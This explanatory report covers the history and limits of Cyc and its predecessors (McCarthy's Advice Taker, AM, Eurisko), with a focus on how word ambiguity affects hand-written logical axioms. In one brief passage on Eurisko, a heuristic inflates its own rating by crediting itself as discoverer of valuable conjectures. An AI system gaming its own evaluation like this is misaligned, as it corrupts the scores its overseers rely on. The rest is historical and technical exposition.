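# Why hand-written knowledge bases such as Cyc did not reach general intelligence, and the part played by ambiguous words

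## What a logical knowledge base is and what gives its terms meaning

Cyc is an artificial intelligence project that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Its aim was to give a computer common sense by writing down in formal logic what nearly everyone knows. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) puts Cyc at tens of millions of hand-written statements and 2,000 person-years of labour, yet it did not reach the general intelligence that Lenat had predicted. This report examines why, and how much of the reason is the ambiguity of the ordinary words from which Cyc took its formal vocabulary.

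A knowledge base is a store of statements in a formal language from which a program, called the inference engine, can draw conclusions. In Cyc, each statement is called an assertion. An axiom is a statement that people enter as true so that others can follow from it, and most of Cyc's axioms are general rules. Lenat (1995) gives some examples in *CYC*: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such things out because readers don't need them. With enough such rules, a program can answer questions whose answers nobody entered. For example, Lenat and Marcus ask how many thumbs the mother of Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandmother had, which a program can answer using a general rule about people.

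### First-order logic and a daughter's first step

Cyc's rules rest on first-order logic, which has a small vocabulary. Names stand for particular things. Predicates stand for properties and relations, so that `parent(x, y)` means that x is a parent of y. The letters x and y are variables, placeholders for any object. Connectives join statements together: ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not", ⇒ for "if … then". Finally there are two quantifiers, ∀x for "for all x" and ∃x for "there exists an x". (Cyc's own language, CycL, adds features of higher-order logic, which can also quantify over properties and relations.)

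The order of the quantifiers matters, and English often hides it. Lenat and Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The grammar is the same, but Swedes share a king and do not share a mother. In symbols the difference is plain:

`∃x ∀y (Swede(y) ⇒ king(x, y))`

`∀y (Swede(y) ⇒ ∃x mother(x, y))`

The upper line means that one x is king of every Swede. The lower line means that each Swede has a mother, possibly a different one for each. An English speaker picks the right reading from what she knows about monarchies and families, but whoever writes the logic has to choose which of the two forms to use.

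In Lenat and Marcus's worked example, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether that person is smiling. Before a program can answer, someone must put the situation into symbols. If p is the person, d the daughter and e the event, then `daughter(p, d)` holds, p sees e, e is an event of walking, d performs e, and there is no earlier event in which d walked. The last condition expresses "first".

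Nothing in the situation mentions love or smiling, so the program needs axioms to bridge the gap, and Lenat and Marcus supply six. One is that people love their children:

`∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))`

For any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y. Another is that a person's daughter is one of their children, which comes out in the same notation as

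`∀x ∀y (daughter(x, y) ⇒ parent(x, y))`

The other four, in English, are that people are happy to learn that someone they love has achieved something significant, that a first step is a significant achievement, that anyone who sees an event knows who is doing what, and that people smile when something makes them happy.

The engine begins by assuming the opposite of what it wants to show, namely that p is not smiling, and then hunts for a contradiction. Lenat and Marcus spell out the opening moves and leave the rest to the reader, but the whole chain runs roughly like this:

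1. The conclusion of the daughter axiom, `parent(x, y)`, matches a condition of the axiom about love. Joined together, they yield a new rule: people love their daughters.
2. p is a person and d is p's daughter, so p loves d.
3. p sees the event, so p knows that d is walking.
4. d has never walked before, so this is a first step and therefore a significant achievement.
5. p has learned that someone p loves has achieved something significant, so p is happy.
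6. p is smiling.

This contradicts the assumption that p is not smiling, so the assumption is false. Anyone who asks "why?" can read the chain of reasoning as an explanation.

The inference still has two gaps. The axiom about first steps applies to people, and the situation doesn't establish that d is a person, so the engine would need a further rule that the children of people are people. Also, p can see who is walking, but not that she has never walked before. A parent who spent yesterday at the office might have missed the first step. A human reader fills both gaps without noticing them, whereas an inference engine stops. Gaps like these help explain why the axioms ran into the millions, and finding the right half-dozen among them is slow.

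The conclusion is also uncertain. Sound logic never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, but "people love their children" is true only for the most part. Cyc treats it as a default rule, which holds unless the system has recorded an exception. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result an argument rather than a proof, and they concede that a long chain of usually true steps can end in error. If six independent rules each hold 95% of the time, all six hold together only about 74% of the time.

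### What the symbols are about

Human readers rely on the English names of the predicates above to understand them, but the engine doesn't use the names' English meanings. If `loves` were replaced with `R17` throughout, every step of the deduction would still go through. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) describes a formal language as a collection of strings over an alphabet, whose formulas get whatever meaning they have from the rules of deduction and from a semantics.

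Terms in a logical language get their meaning from an interpretation. An interpretation specifies a domain, which is the collection of objects under discussion, and assigns one of those objects to each name. It also assigns to each predicate the objects, or pairs of objects, that the predicate is true of. These choices make every sentence either true or false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains for a small sample language. A conclusion follows from a set of axioms if no interpretation makes all the axioms true and the conclusion false.

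Take two axioms about families:

`∀x ∀y (parent(x, y) ⇒ older(x, y))`

`∀x ∀y (older(x, y) ⇒ ¬older(y, x))`

Suppose a knowledge base has two axioms, that parents are older than their children and that no two people are each older than the other. Both are true if the domain is everyone who has ever lived and the predicates have their usual sense. They are also true if the domain is the positive whole numbers, `parent(x, y)` means that x is twice y, and `older(x, y)` means that x is greater than y. An engine can deduce from these axioms that nobody is a parent of their own parent. Under the arithmetical reading, this means that no two numbers are each double the other, which is also correct.

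Adding the axiom "someone has two different parents" rules out this reading, because every number has only one double. But if `parent` means "is twice or three times", all three axioms are true of the numbers again. More axioms can rule out more interpretations, sometimes a great many, but they can never leave only one. Given any interpretation that makes a set of axioms true, one can replace each object in the domain with a stand-in, such as each person with a number on a list, and adjust the predicates to match, without changing the truth value of any sentence.

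Axioms can also rule out too much. Taken strictly, the axiom that every person has a mother who is also a person, and is older than her child, requires infinitely many people, because the line of mothers can never begin. It therefore excludes every interpretation with finitely many people, including the actual world. Lenat and Marcus mention it to show that even such a safe rule needs exceptions.

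Unintended interpretations do less harm than one might expect if the knowledge base is used only for deduction. Whatever follows from the axioms is true in every interpretation that makes the axioms true. If the intended reading is one of these, the conclusions are true on that reading, even if they are also true of numbers. The conclusions can be false on the intended reading when the axioms, taken together, are true of nothing their writers had in mind.

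Cyc's engineers narrowed what a predicate could mean partly by restricting the kinds of thing it can relate. In *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues give the example of `biologicalMother`, which relates an animal to a female animal and never relates anything to itself. Constraints like these let the system reject a statement that Julia gave birth to a prime number. But they do not distinguish mothers from sisters, because they are equally true of both. Cyc's terms also have comments in English. The comment on `SocialGathering` explains that people waiting for a lift do not normally count as a social gathering, since nobody expects them to talk to each other. The comment helps human readers, but in CycL it is only a string of characters.

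Critics complained that OpenCyc, the free public subset of Cyc, lacked rules spelling out what its terms mean. Matuszek and colleagues grant that the complaint has some merit, but reply that the constraints already contain a huge body of such knowledge and express it more efficiently than separate axioms would. The reply is partly right, since constraints do prevent a good deal of nonsense, but two people can still use the same term grammatically for different things.

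### Ambiguity, vagueness and context

A word is ambiguous if it has several distinct senses. "Bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. Suppose one person writes the axiom that every bank has employees, and another records that a grassy slope is a bank. If the knowledge base uses the single formal term `Bank` for both, its inference engine will conclude that the slope has employees. Each statement is true in the sense its writer intended, but no single sense of "bank" makes both true.

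Formal languages are supposed to avoid this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the policy that no symbol serves two purposes, and within any one interpretation a predicate applies to exactly one set of objects. Logic also handles structural ambiguity well. "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy" can be grouped in two ways, and parentheses force the writer to pick one. But the policy governs only the language, and no rule of grammar can check whether dozens of ontologists, the staff who write Cyc's knowledge in CycL, all had the same set of objects in mind for a term. Somebody would soon notice if they used "bank" in different senses, but such differences are harder to notice in words whose senses are more similar, such as "person".

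Lenat and Marcus think the ambiguity of words affects language but not the knowledge itself. For them, it is a fact about the world that a writing pen is smaller than a penitentiary, and it would be a fact even if English had never used "pen" for both. They are surely right about pens, but the argument applies to the rest of the vocabulary only if each formal term no longer carries the other senses of the word it was taken from.

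Vagueness is a different problem from ambiguity. "Tall", said of people, has one sense, but some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Splitting the word into two formal terms doesn't help, because there is no second sense. A classical interpretation must still put every person either inside or outside the set of tall people, so an axiom about tall people assumes a sharp boundary that English usage doesn't provide.

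A statement depends on context when its truth varies with the circumstances even though its words keep the same senses. "It is dark now" is true at midnight and false at noon. Lenat notes that "now", "it" and "he" have a definite meaning only at a particular point in a conversation. Words that depend less obviously on context can mislead in the same way. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006) imagine a father who tells his child that Dracula is a vampire and, a moment later, that vampires do not exist. "Vampire" has the same sense in both statements, but the first is about a story and the second is about the world.

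These distinctions matter for explaining Cyc's shortcomings because the problems need different solutions. Separate formal terms can deal with "bank", and a label for the context can reconcile the father's two answers, but neither method helps with "tall".

### The project's own standard of success

Ambiguous words were part of Lenat's case for writing axioms by hand. In "The box is in the pen", "pen" means an enclosure, while in "The pen is in the box" it means a writing tool. Anyone who knows a few things about boxes and pens picks the right sense at once. A program without that knowledge cannot read the sentences properly, so it cannot get the knowledge from books, and people would have to supply it. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, had already blamed the lack of a substantial base of real-world knowledge for the failure of both machine learning and language understanding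 to scale up.

Lenat compared this to priming a pump. In 1995 he described a plan in which a million hand-written axioms would form a critical mass, which the system would use from the mid-1990s to gather more knowledge through language understanding and machine learning. Panton and colleagues list three ten-year stages in the original plan: building the knowledge base, then language understanding and dialogue, then automated discovery. According to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the forecast extended to a system that would conduct scientific experiments on its own. For the Cyc project, general intelligence meant a system that keeps learning by reading and by experiment, without people entering what it learns.

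The project set this demanding standard for itself, and it is fairly easy to check. A knowledge base could answer many questions and succeed commercially without meeting it. Lenat and Marcus later listed a broader set of sixteen capabilities for a trustworthy general AI, including explanation, deduction and analogy, and treated learning as drawing on all of them. By then the knowledge base had more than ten times the planned million axioms, and people were still checking each new axiom by hand before it was added.

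## 1958 to 1984: from the first proposals to the decision to start Cyc

The idea behind Cyc was 26 years old when the project began in 1984. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed it in "Programs with Common Sense", a talk he gave in Teddington, England, in November 1958. He described a program, the Advice Taker, that people could improve by giving it statements in logic instead of rewriting its code. The program would hold a list of statements about its situation and goals, deduce consequences from them, and act whenever a consequence had the form "do this".

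McCarthy's example was a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program starts with particular facts, such as `at(I, desk)` and `at(desk, home)`, and a few general rules. One rule is that a person can drive between any two places in the county. With n places there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and McCarthy thought entering each one would be cheating. Another rule is that `at` is transitive, so if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. From these facts and rules the program should deduce `do(go(desk, car, walking))`, or in English, "walk to your car".

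The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, objected. He argued that if a man can be "at" his desk, then "at" must mean something like being part of a thing or right beside it, and that relation isn't transitive. If it were, a long enough chain of neighbours would put everything beside everything else. McCarthy answered that he had never meant the English word, and that `at` was a convenient label for the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it. That is a fair reply for one symbol in one example, but the definition fits even this example loosely, since a man at his desk is not a place inside a desk.

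Bar-Hillel also asked how a machine with millions of facts would find the few it needed. McCarthy suggested filing rules under the goals they serve. The program would look first under "I want to be at the airport", then under "I want to be at x", then under "I want x". He left the details to a later paper. Bar-Hillel thought that a sound version of the argument would also have to cover taxis, the time of the flight and the speed of the car, and so would be many orders of magnitude more complex. McCarthy believed that the conceptual difficulties all showed up in the small example, and that making the model bigger would be easy once somebody had solved them.

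For the next twenty years nobody tried it on a large scale. In 1978 Patrick Hayes, a British AI researcher, called for a committee to write down all of everyday physics as axioms. *Naive Physics*, a short survey of the field, gives his aim as describing the world as most people think about it, rather than as physicists do. Each member would take a cluster of related concepts, such as liquids or support, and the committee would meet occasionally to fit the pieces together. Hayes wanted no programs written until the axioms were largely complete, because he feared that the shortcuts needed to get a program running would corrupt them.

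He also wanted many axioms for each concept, because he thought a few would not be enough to determine what the symbols mean. McCarthy agreed that a term's meaning depends on the whole formalism, but he doubted that the number of axioms per concept was the right measure, because there is no well-defined way to count facts. The committee never met.

### Expert systems

Most of the money and attention in the 1970s went to much narrower programs called expert systems. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1983) defines an expert system as a program meant to embody the knowledge and ability of an expert in some domain. Dendral, for example, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings, using chemists' rules about where molecules tend to break.

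These programs often did well on the cases their builders had in mind but were brittle on others. McCarthy used "brittle" to mean that they were hard to extend beyond their planned scope and usually gave no indication when they had reached its limits. A common example is a medical program that diagnoses measles when a user describes the reddish spots on a rusty car, because no doctor had thought to specify that patients are alive.

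Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd give a more realistic case in their 1985 article. An expert enters the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the answer is yes, then the patient has x. The rule looks sensible and works until somebody lies about a family history of insanity. The expert then has to add an exception. The program could not predict the need for this exception, because the English names in the rule give it no information about doctors or interviews.

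Their remedy was to tie such terms to general knowledge. Suppose the expert says only that asking in an interview is a kind of querying. If the knowledge base already holds the conditions for successful communication and accurate memory, the program can negate each condition to list the ways the rule can fail: the patient misunderstood the question, misremembered, or didn't want to tell the truth, or the doctor misunderstood the reply. Nobody has to think of these exceptions one by one. This is probably the best short argument anyone wrote for Cyc, and it doesn't depend on Cyc learning by itself.

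The other trouble with expert systems was getting the knowledge out of the experts. Lenat (1982) wrote in *The Nature of Heuristics* that experts asked for their rules of thumb usually deny having any or give only a small fraction of them. The rules seldom appear in textbooks either, which is why doctors need internships. One way round this was to ask the expert for a rule about each object and operation in the field, and then about each pair of them, which comes to 4,950 pairs in a field with 100 objects and operations.

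### AM

A program that found its own rules would make the interviews unnecessary. Lenat had taken a step in that direction with his doctoral project, AM (for "Automated Mathematician"). Lenat (1976) treated mathematical discovery as a search guided by heuristics, which are rules of thumb that suggest what is worth trying in a given situation. AM began with 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics.

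Each concept was a record with up to 25 fields, such as its definition, examples, generalisations and estimated worth. AM also kept an agenda of tasks, such as "find examples of this concept", and rated each task by the reasons in its favour. It repeatedly took the highest-rated task and ran the heuristics that applied, which could fill in fields, create new concepts or add tasks to the agenda.

One heuristic Lenat describes is, roughly, to look at the inputs for which a function produces extreme outputs. For the function that takes a number to the set of its divisors, very small sets are extreme, so the heuristic suggests collecting the numbers with no divisors, with one, with two and with three. No number has zero divisors, and only 1 has exactly one. The numbers with exactly two are the primes. Those with three are all perfect squares, and their square roots are again the primes, which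 suggests that primes are worth a closer look.

AM arrived in this way at the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Lenat watched the runs and gave each concept he recognised its usual name. Eventually the results became trivial, and AM stopped with a warning that no task on its agenda had a rating over 200.

Lenat explained this with some simple accounting. About two dozen heuristics had contributed to each discovery, and each heuristic had contributed to about two dozen discoveries. Counting the pairings both ways gives

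`24 × discoveries = 24 × heuristics`

so 250 heuristics yield about 250 discoveries. The equation describes the runs without explaining them. The explanation offered by Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, is that AM could open up new fields but could not discover powerful heuristics specific to them. Rules that suit sets do only so much for numbers. When Lenat added heuristics by hand, the discoveries picked up for a while and then dried up again, which fits this account.

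Other researchers had trouble checking any of it. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance, and that such work gave nobody a stable base to build on. Lenat had not published the code. In his thesis he stated the heuristics in English, and some were very vague. For example, a certain kind of conjecture is interesting "if it is frequently used", but he did not specify how frequently. Ritchie and Hanna also suspected that the program chose its tasks in a more complicated way than the thesis described. If so, the heuristics might deserve less of the credit for its performance.

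Lenat and Brown blamed many of the complaints on misreading, and said that the code behind phrases like "not very often" was trivial. They granted that the thesis contained real inconsistencies and that Lenat should have provided the code. They also said they had realized while writing the reply that the code for "similar to" and "not often" itself contained a good deal of heuristic knowledge, fitted to elementary mathematics. This tends to support the critics, because it means the rules looked general on account of their English wording but worked partly because of code suited to a single subject.

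### Eurisko

If AM lacked heuristics for new fields, the obvious step was to have it explore heuristics as another field. This proved much harder than Lenat expected. AM had stored its definitions as short LISP programs and found new concepts by making small changes to them. LISP is close enough to mathematics that a changed definition often computes something mathematically interesting. The same kinds of changes to a heuristic nearly always produced a useless or harmful rule.

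Lenat therefore designed a new language for his next program, Eurisko. *EURISKO* describes how the language divides a heuristic into dozens of slots for its conditions, actions and other properties, so that changing one slot usually still produces a meaningful rule. He ran the program in eight domains, including number theory, chip design and the discovery of heuristics.

Eurisko had its most famous success in July 1981 at a tournament of Traveller, a space-battle game in which each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, and a different Eurisko fleet won the next year.

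Lenat credited himself with 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%. Each morning he went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought bad and added others. The other finalist in 1981 had come up with a similar fleet without Eurisko. The program could also go badly wrong when left alone. One heuristic reached almost the highest possible rating because it listed itself as a discoverer whenever a valuable conjecture turned up.

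Eurisko also eventually stalled. It used heuristics about heuristics to find new heuristics, and the heuristics about heuristics stopped helping after a dozen or so uses. Haase writes in *Discovery Systems* that after AM, "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared."

While working on Eurisko, Lenat also found ambiguity in his own notation. He gives six meanings for the entry `Size(Ships) = Large`. It could mean that every ship is large, that a ship is large unless stated otherwise, that there are many ships, or that the records about ships take up a lot of memory. The other two meanings concern the size of the record for the set of all ships and the length of the lists of ships in the records for fleets.

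His policy was to remove such ambiguity when people enter knowledge. He replaced the single term with separate ones for the set of all ships, the typical ship, and the slot that lists a fleet's ships, so that whoever makes an entry has to choose. The policy works well for these six meanings because they differ in logical role, and a programmer can see the difference because the program has to handle each one differently. But none of the six concerns what counts as a ship, and the new terms all inherit that unchanged from the English word.

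### The plan for Cyc

Lenat concluded that both programs had stopped making progress because they lacked general knowledge. He thought people avoid this problem because they can draw analogies from anything they know. A doctor who is stuck, for example, can think of the disease as an enemy to be contained or perhaps infiltrated. A program that knows only medicine has nothing to compare medicine with. So, in his view, a program needed general knowledge before it could learn.

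The two programs are thin evidence for this. They show that a fixed stock of heuristics gets used up, but not that a large stock of everyday facts would be any different. They also worked in fields unusually well suited to automatic discovery. Lenat had written that the tightest limit on such discovery is observability, because few fields let a program collect its own data. A program can test a conjecture about primes by calculating, but for everyday knowledge, such as whether people love their children, it would depend on what people tell it or what it can read.

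In 1984 the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, took on Lenat's project. American companies had founded MCC in response to Japan's large government programme in advanced computing, and it could offer a decade of funding, which was rare in the field.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd published the plan the following year. It had three stages:

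1. Until 1988, a small group of researchers would encode about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, each of a different type. Lions and tigers count as one type, but cheese and cheesemaking as two.
2. From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 lightly trained people would add the other 99%, about 30,000 articles, by copying the nearest existing entry and editing it.
3. From the mid-1990s, other programs would draw on the knowledge base, and products would follow.

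They estimated that the second stage would take about 150 person-years. They assumed that each person would handle one paragraph a day, and most of the articles are one paragraph long, so the estimate implies about 200 working days a year. It excludes the slower work on the first 400 articles, and it is less than a tenth of the labour that had gone into Cyc by 2023.

For each early article, the researchers also wrote down what its writer had taken for granted. The first article, about the fuel coke, calls it the residue of coal heated without air, but doesn't mention that people make coke because it is worth more to them than the coal. In autumn 1985, an average article needed dozens of new common-sense entries. The researchers guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new entry for every ten articles. If the rate didn't fall, they wrote, they might need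 a new way of organising the knowledge to keep it from exploding in size.

Lenat's knowledge pump depends on that falling rate. It is named after the hand pump that needs some water poured in before it will draw any up. Each entry would make the next one easier to write. Someone adding `Patients`, for example, could copy `Students`, which already records that its members are people who receive a service, and change a few lines. Later, the program would use analogies to propose entries and do some of the editing. With enough knowledge it could partly translate a sentence into its own language for a person to correct, and eventually it would read unaided. The 1985 article describes this last step cautiously, mainly as a way to speed up the encyclopedia work if that fell behind, and most of the savings it promises are in staff time.

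The plan set aside almost no time for ambiguity. The team assumed that introspection would usually settle a sentence's meaning at once, and that Cyc could record any remaining disagreements. Yet the same article lists six meanings for the sentence "Grebes have small wings". For example, the wings might be small in absolute terms, small relative to the rest of the bird, or small compared with the wings of other water birds. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are smaller in proportion to its body than those of a typical water bird. The team created a separate relation for each of the six meanings.

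They did foresee that a large staff might use the same term in different ways. They thought it would help to copy existing entries and to build in hundreds or thousands of constraints that could catch someone misusing a slot. But two different meanings can satisfy the same constraints, as with mothers and sisters.

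## 1984 to 1995: writing the axioms by hand

The team soon lost interest in most of the encyclopedia articles' content. By 1990, noting what each author took for granted had gone from a side task to the main one. The team described this change as a move "from the black to the white", meaning from the ink on the page to the space around it.

Panton and colleagues illustrate the difference with the sentence "President Abraham Lincoln was assassinated". Encyclopedias record facts like the assassination. Cyc needed the facts that anyone who understands the sentence already knows, for example that Lincoln was not president two months later, that he was not alive 300 years earlier, and that nobody can assassinate a chair.

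One early test case was "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." The second sentence makes sense only to a reader who knows something about death and war, and about why a man might grieve for an enemy. Lenat told the journalist Clive Thompson that he and a few collaborators covered about 150 feet of wall with notes and arrows while working out the concepts involved. Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable* excerpts Thompson's 2001 magazine story, "The Know-It-All Machine".

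### From a sentence to an axiom

Things that nobody writes down are hard to list from memory, so the ontologists used ordinary text as a prompt. They read random passages and looked for places where the writer had relied on readers to resolve an ambiguity. Lenat and Marcus give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Grammatically, "its" could refer to the horse or the barn, but readers pick the horse without noticing the ambiguity. If "head" were "roof", they would pick the barn. So they must know that horses have heads, barns have roofs, and barns don't have heads.

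Before entering an axiom, the ontologist tries to make it more general. "Horses have heads" can become "animals have heads", which Lenat and Marcus consider a moderately good generalisation. The axiom only has to be true by default, so exceptions such as jellyfish, which don't have heads, are acceptable.

The ontologist asks what else everyone knows about heads. A horse has only one, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another horse. The head joins the body at the top of the neck, faces forward, and is about a tenth of the body's size. Some of these facts apply more widely than the original axiom did. For example, anything with a head has, by default, just one. The word "its" has now led to about nine axioms.

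The next step is to write them in CycL. Witbrock (2009), of Cycorp, the company that took over the project from MCC in 1995, uses "All dogs have ears" as a teaching example. On the same pattern, the rule about heads would be roughly

`(#$implies (#$isa ?X #$Animal) (#$anatomicalBodyParts ?X #$Head))`

The relation comes first in each pair of parentheses, `#$` marks a formal term, and a variable without a quantifier, such as `?X`, means "for all x". The formula means that if x is an animal, then x has a head among its body parts.

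When Cyc has no term for something an ontologist wants to write about, the ontologist has to decide whether to create one. In 1985, Lenat and his colleagues had a rule that they would not create a term for a group such as one-legged sushi-loving programmers unless there was more to say about its members than already followed from their being one-legged, loving sushi and writing programs.

Each assertion also gets one of five truth values: true or false by default, true or false without exception, or unknown. David Auerbach, in an article quoted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, argues that the team had to write a longer rule even for "Cats have four legs", to allow for injuries and mutations, and that the burden of such exceptions snowballed. This overstates the difficulty for cats, because a default rule can stay as it is, and a three-legged cat needs only one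 assertion about that cat. His argument is stronger where exceptions come in whole classes. For example, the default that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts fails during heart surgery and in the dark, and somebody has to write a rule for each of those situations.

Software helped with two of the steps. Suppose an ontologist writes "different horses don't share a leg". One tool helps her move up the hierarchy of categories from "horse" to "physical object" and from "leg" to "physical part", to reach "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Lenat and Marcus would generalize no further, because many objects share other things, such as an owner or a country of origin.

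They have arguably gone too far already. A finger is part of a hand and also part of a body, and the hand and the body are different physical objects. The same is true of any object whose parts have parts of their own, so exceptions are common, unlike two-headed calves. The axiom works if "different objects" means separate objects, neither of which contains the other, which its writers surely meant but did not write.

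The other tool searches for existing assertions that seem to contradict the new one. Lenat and Marcus welcome such conflicts, because both assertions are usually true under different circumstances, such as in different years. The ontologist then puts each assertion in the appropriate microtheory, Cyc's name for a context.

### From frames to logic

The first version of Cyc, built before CycL existed, stored its knowledge in frames, which are records with labelled slots, much like those in AM. The frame for irrigating, for instance, had slots showing that irrigating is a kind of transporting, that it transports water, that the destination is the ground, and that the recipients are plants.

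Each slot links one thing to another, which works well for simple facts but is awkward for nearly everything else. Lenat gives examples of statements the team had trouble expressing. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three things. "Every married person married someone" needs two quantifiers. "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize" has one statement inside another, inside a third. The team also wanted to make assertions about assertions, such as that one rule has more exceptions than another.

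By the late 1980s the team had replaced frames with CycL, in which all of these are possible. Around the same time they stopped giving every assertion a number for how likely it was to be true. Builders of expert systems had used such numbers too, and had ended up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule would narrowly override another. Any two numbers can be compared, so when dozens of people make up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, they also rank a vast number of pairs that nobody has thought about. The team switched to treating assertions as true by default, and where it mattered which of two was likelier, someone recorded that as another assertion.

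These changes meant re-entering much of the knowledge base in the new language, so the team claimed about a million assertions in 1995, the same as in 1989. Lenat defended the rework as necessary for a project of that scale, and he was probably right, because a knowledge base that could not express "every married person married someone" would have captured little common sense.

### "John gave Mary a book"

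A more expressive language still leaves open how to use it. The obvious way to write "John gave Mary a book" is with a predicate that takes three arguments, for the giver, the recipient and the gift:

`gave(John, Mary, Book1)`

A predicate with three arguments can record that John gave Mary a book, but it has no place to add that this happened last August. The ontologist could define a new version with a fourth argument for the date, but then someone else will want to record that it happened in the library, or that the book was a birthday present. Five such optional details give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, each needing its own predicate. The engine would also need rules linking these predicates, so that it could conclude from "John gave Mary a book in the library" that John gave Mary a book.

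Cyc's solution came from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who had proposed that sentences about actions refer to events. The event becomes an object with a name of its own, say e, and each detail becomes a separate statement about it:

`is-a(e, Giving)`

`giver(e, John)`

`recipient(e, Mary)`

`gift(e, Book1)`

The date is one more statement, `date(e, LastAugust)`, and the place is another. Adding them doesn't require changing the earlier statements or defining a new kind of giving. The engine no longer needs a special rule to conclude that John gave Mary a book, because the statements that express this are already there and it can ignore the rest. General rules are also easier to write. For example, "Whoever performs an action is alive at the time" covers giving, singing and cutting one's nails. According to Witbrock, by 2009 Cyc had over 11,000 types of event and over 400 relations for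 describing who or what played which part in them.

The method does require someone to decide what counts as one event. Matuszek and colleagues show how Cyc represents Martin Luther's burning of a papal document in Wittenberg on 10 December 1520. The date, the place, Luther's presence and the attendance of at least 40 university students are all separate assertions about a social gathering. The burning itself is another event, which is part of the gathering, and some further action of Luther's caused it, such as holding a match to the paper. (He would not have had a match in 1520, but the axioms don't depend on it.)

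They also distinguish the document as a written work from the copy that Luther burned. Otherwise Cyc would conclude that the work no longer existed. An English speaker can use "the document" for either and rarely has to think about which one is meant, but the ontologist has to choose each time.

### The melted statue

In another of Thompson's stories, Cyc answered that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. The team had entered that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, and the program had applied this to the statue. No one had thought to add that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape.

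Mistakes like this can easily arise because Cyc passes properties down its hierarchy. Whatever is true of animals by default is also true of horses, so once someone has written "animals have heads", nobody needs to write it again for horses. But if one person files bronze statues under bronze, and another writes that bronze remains the same kind of thing when it melts, the statues inherit a property that belongs only to the metal.

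Part of the remedy is to separate stuff from objects. Cyc has one category for kinds of stuff, such as bronze or peanut butter, and another for kinds of object, such as statues or tables. With this distinction, Cyc can correctly conclude that when a bronze statue is sawn in two, both halves are still bronze but neither is a statue. To handle melting, the ontologist has to add an axiom that a statue stops existing when it loses its shape.

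Another question is how the statue is related to the bronze it consists of. If they are the same object, that object both survives the melting and doesn't. If they are two objects, that contradicts another piece of common sense on Panton and colleagues' list, that no two objects can occupy the same space at once. Treating them as two objects also complicates weighing, since each weighs 50 kilos but together they do not weigh 100.

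A third option is to treat only the bronze as an object, and "statue" as a description that applies while the bronze has the right shape, just as "teenager" applies to a person for seven years. This makes melting easy to handle. But if a restorer gradually replaced all the bronze, most people would say it was still the same statue, and on this account it would not be.

Philosophers have argued about such cases since Aristotle, who also used a bronze statue as an example. Lenat wanted several partial theories that would together cover the common cases, without settling the argument. That seems sensible for a program that will mostly answer everyday questions. Still, everyone who writes axioms about statues, coins or wedding rings has to follow the same choice, or at least know which choice a given axiom depends on.

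The other difficulty is noticing that an axiom is missing. People noticed the gap about statues only because somebody asked about melting one. Cyc also once inferred from the people in its records that everyone in the world was a friend of Doug Lenat's.

### One rule in place of a hundred million

If the team had needed a separate axiom for every fact of this kind, the project would have been hopeless from the start. Lenat and Marcus discuss how Cyc can tell that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are not the same individual. A table of all pairs of individuals would need more than 10²⁰ entries. A rule that no moose is a mouse is much better, but to cover just the 10,000 most common types of living thing in this way would take (10⁴)², or a hundred million rules. (Half that number is enough, since a rule that no moose is a mouse also means that no mouse is a moose.)

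Instead, the ontologists connected Cyc to the Linnaean taxonomy, which biologists use to classify living things into species, genera, families and higher groups. They then added a single rule, which was to assume that two groups in the taxonomy have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other. Mice and mammals can therefore overlap, because mice are mammals, but mice and moose cannot. Cyc still needed a link from each group to the group above it, or somewhat more than 10,000 links for 10,000 types, but biologists had already worked those out.

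Lenat gives a similar example about occupations, of which Cyc had about a thousand in 1995. One general rule, plus a thousand assertions such as "surgeons are doctors", made it unnecessary to write a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons".

Rules like these work well when the categories form a tree, so that any two are either nested or separate. Biologists designed their taxonomy that way, but many everyday categories overlap. The same woman can be a surgeon, a patient, a mother and a tenant, and no single rule determines which of these can go together. The rules therefore save an enormous amount of work for animals such as moose and mice, but not for every kind of category.

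The choice of categories also affects how many rules a knowledge base needs. In a 2022 essay, Lenat recalled a Japanese project whose top-level distinction, between things with souls and things without, separated large trees from small ones. Its builders therefore had to state twice that trees need water. Lenat concluded that a poor choice of categories makes a knowledge base longer but not wrong. This is true of categories that are too narrow, as in the Japanese project, but a category that is too broad can produce false conclusions, as in the statue example.

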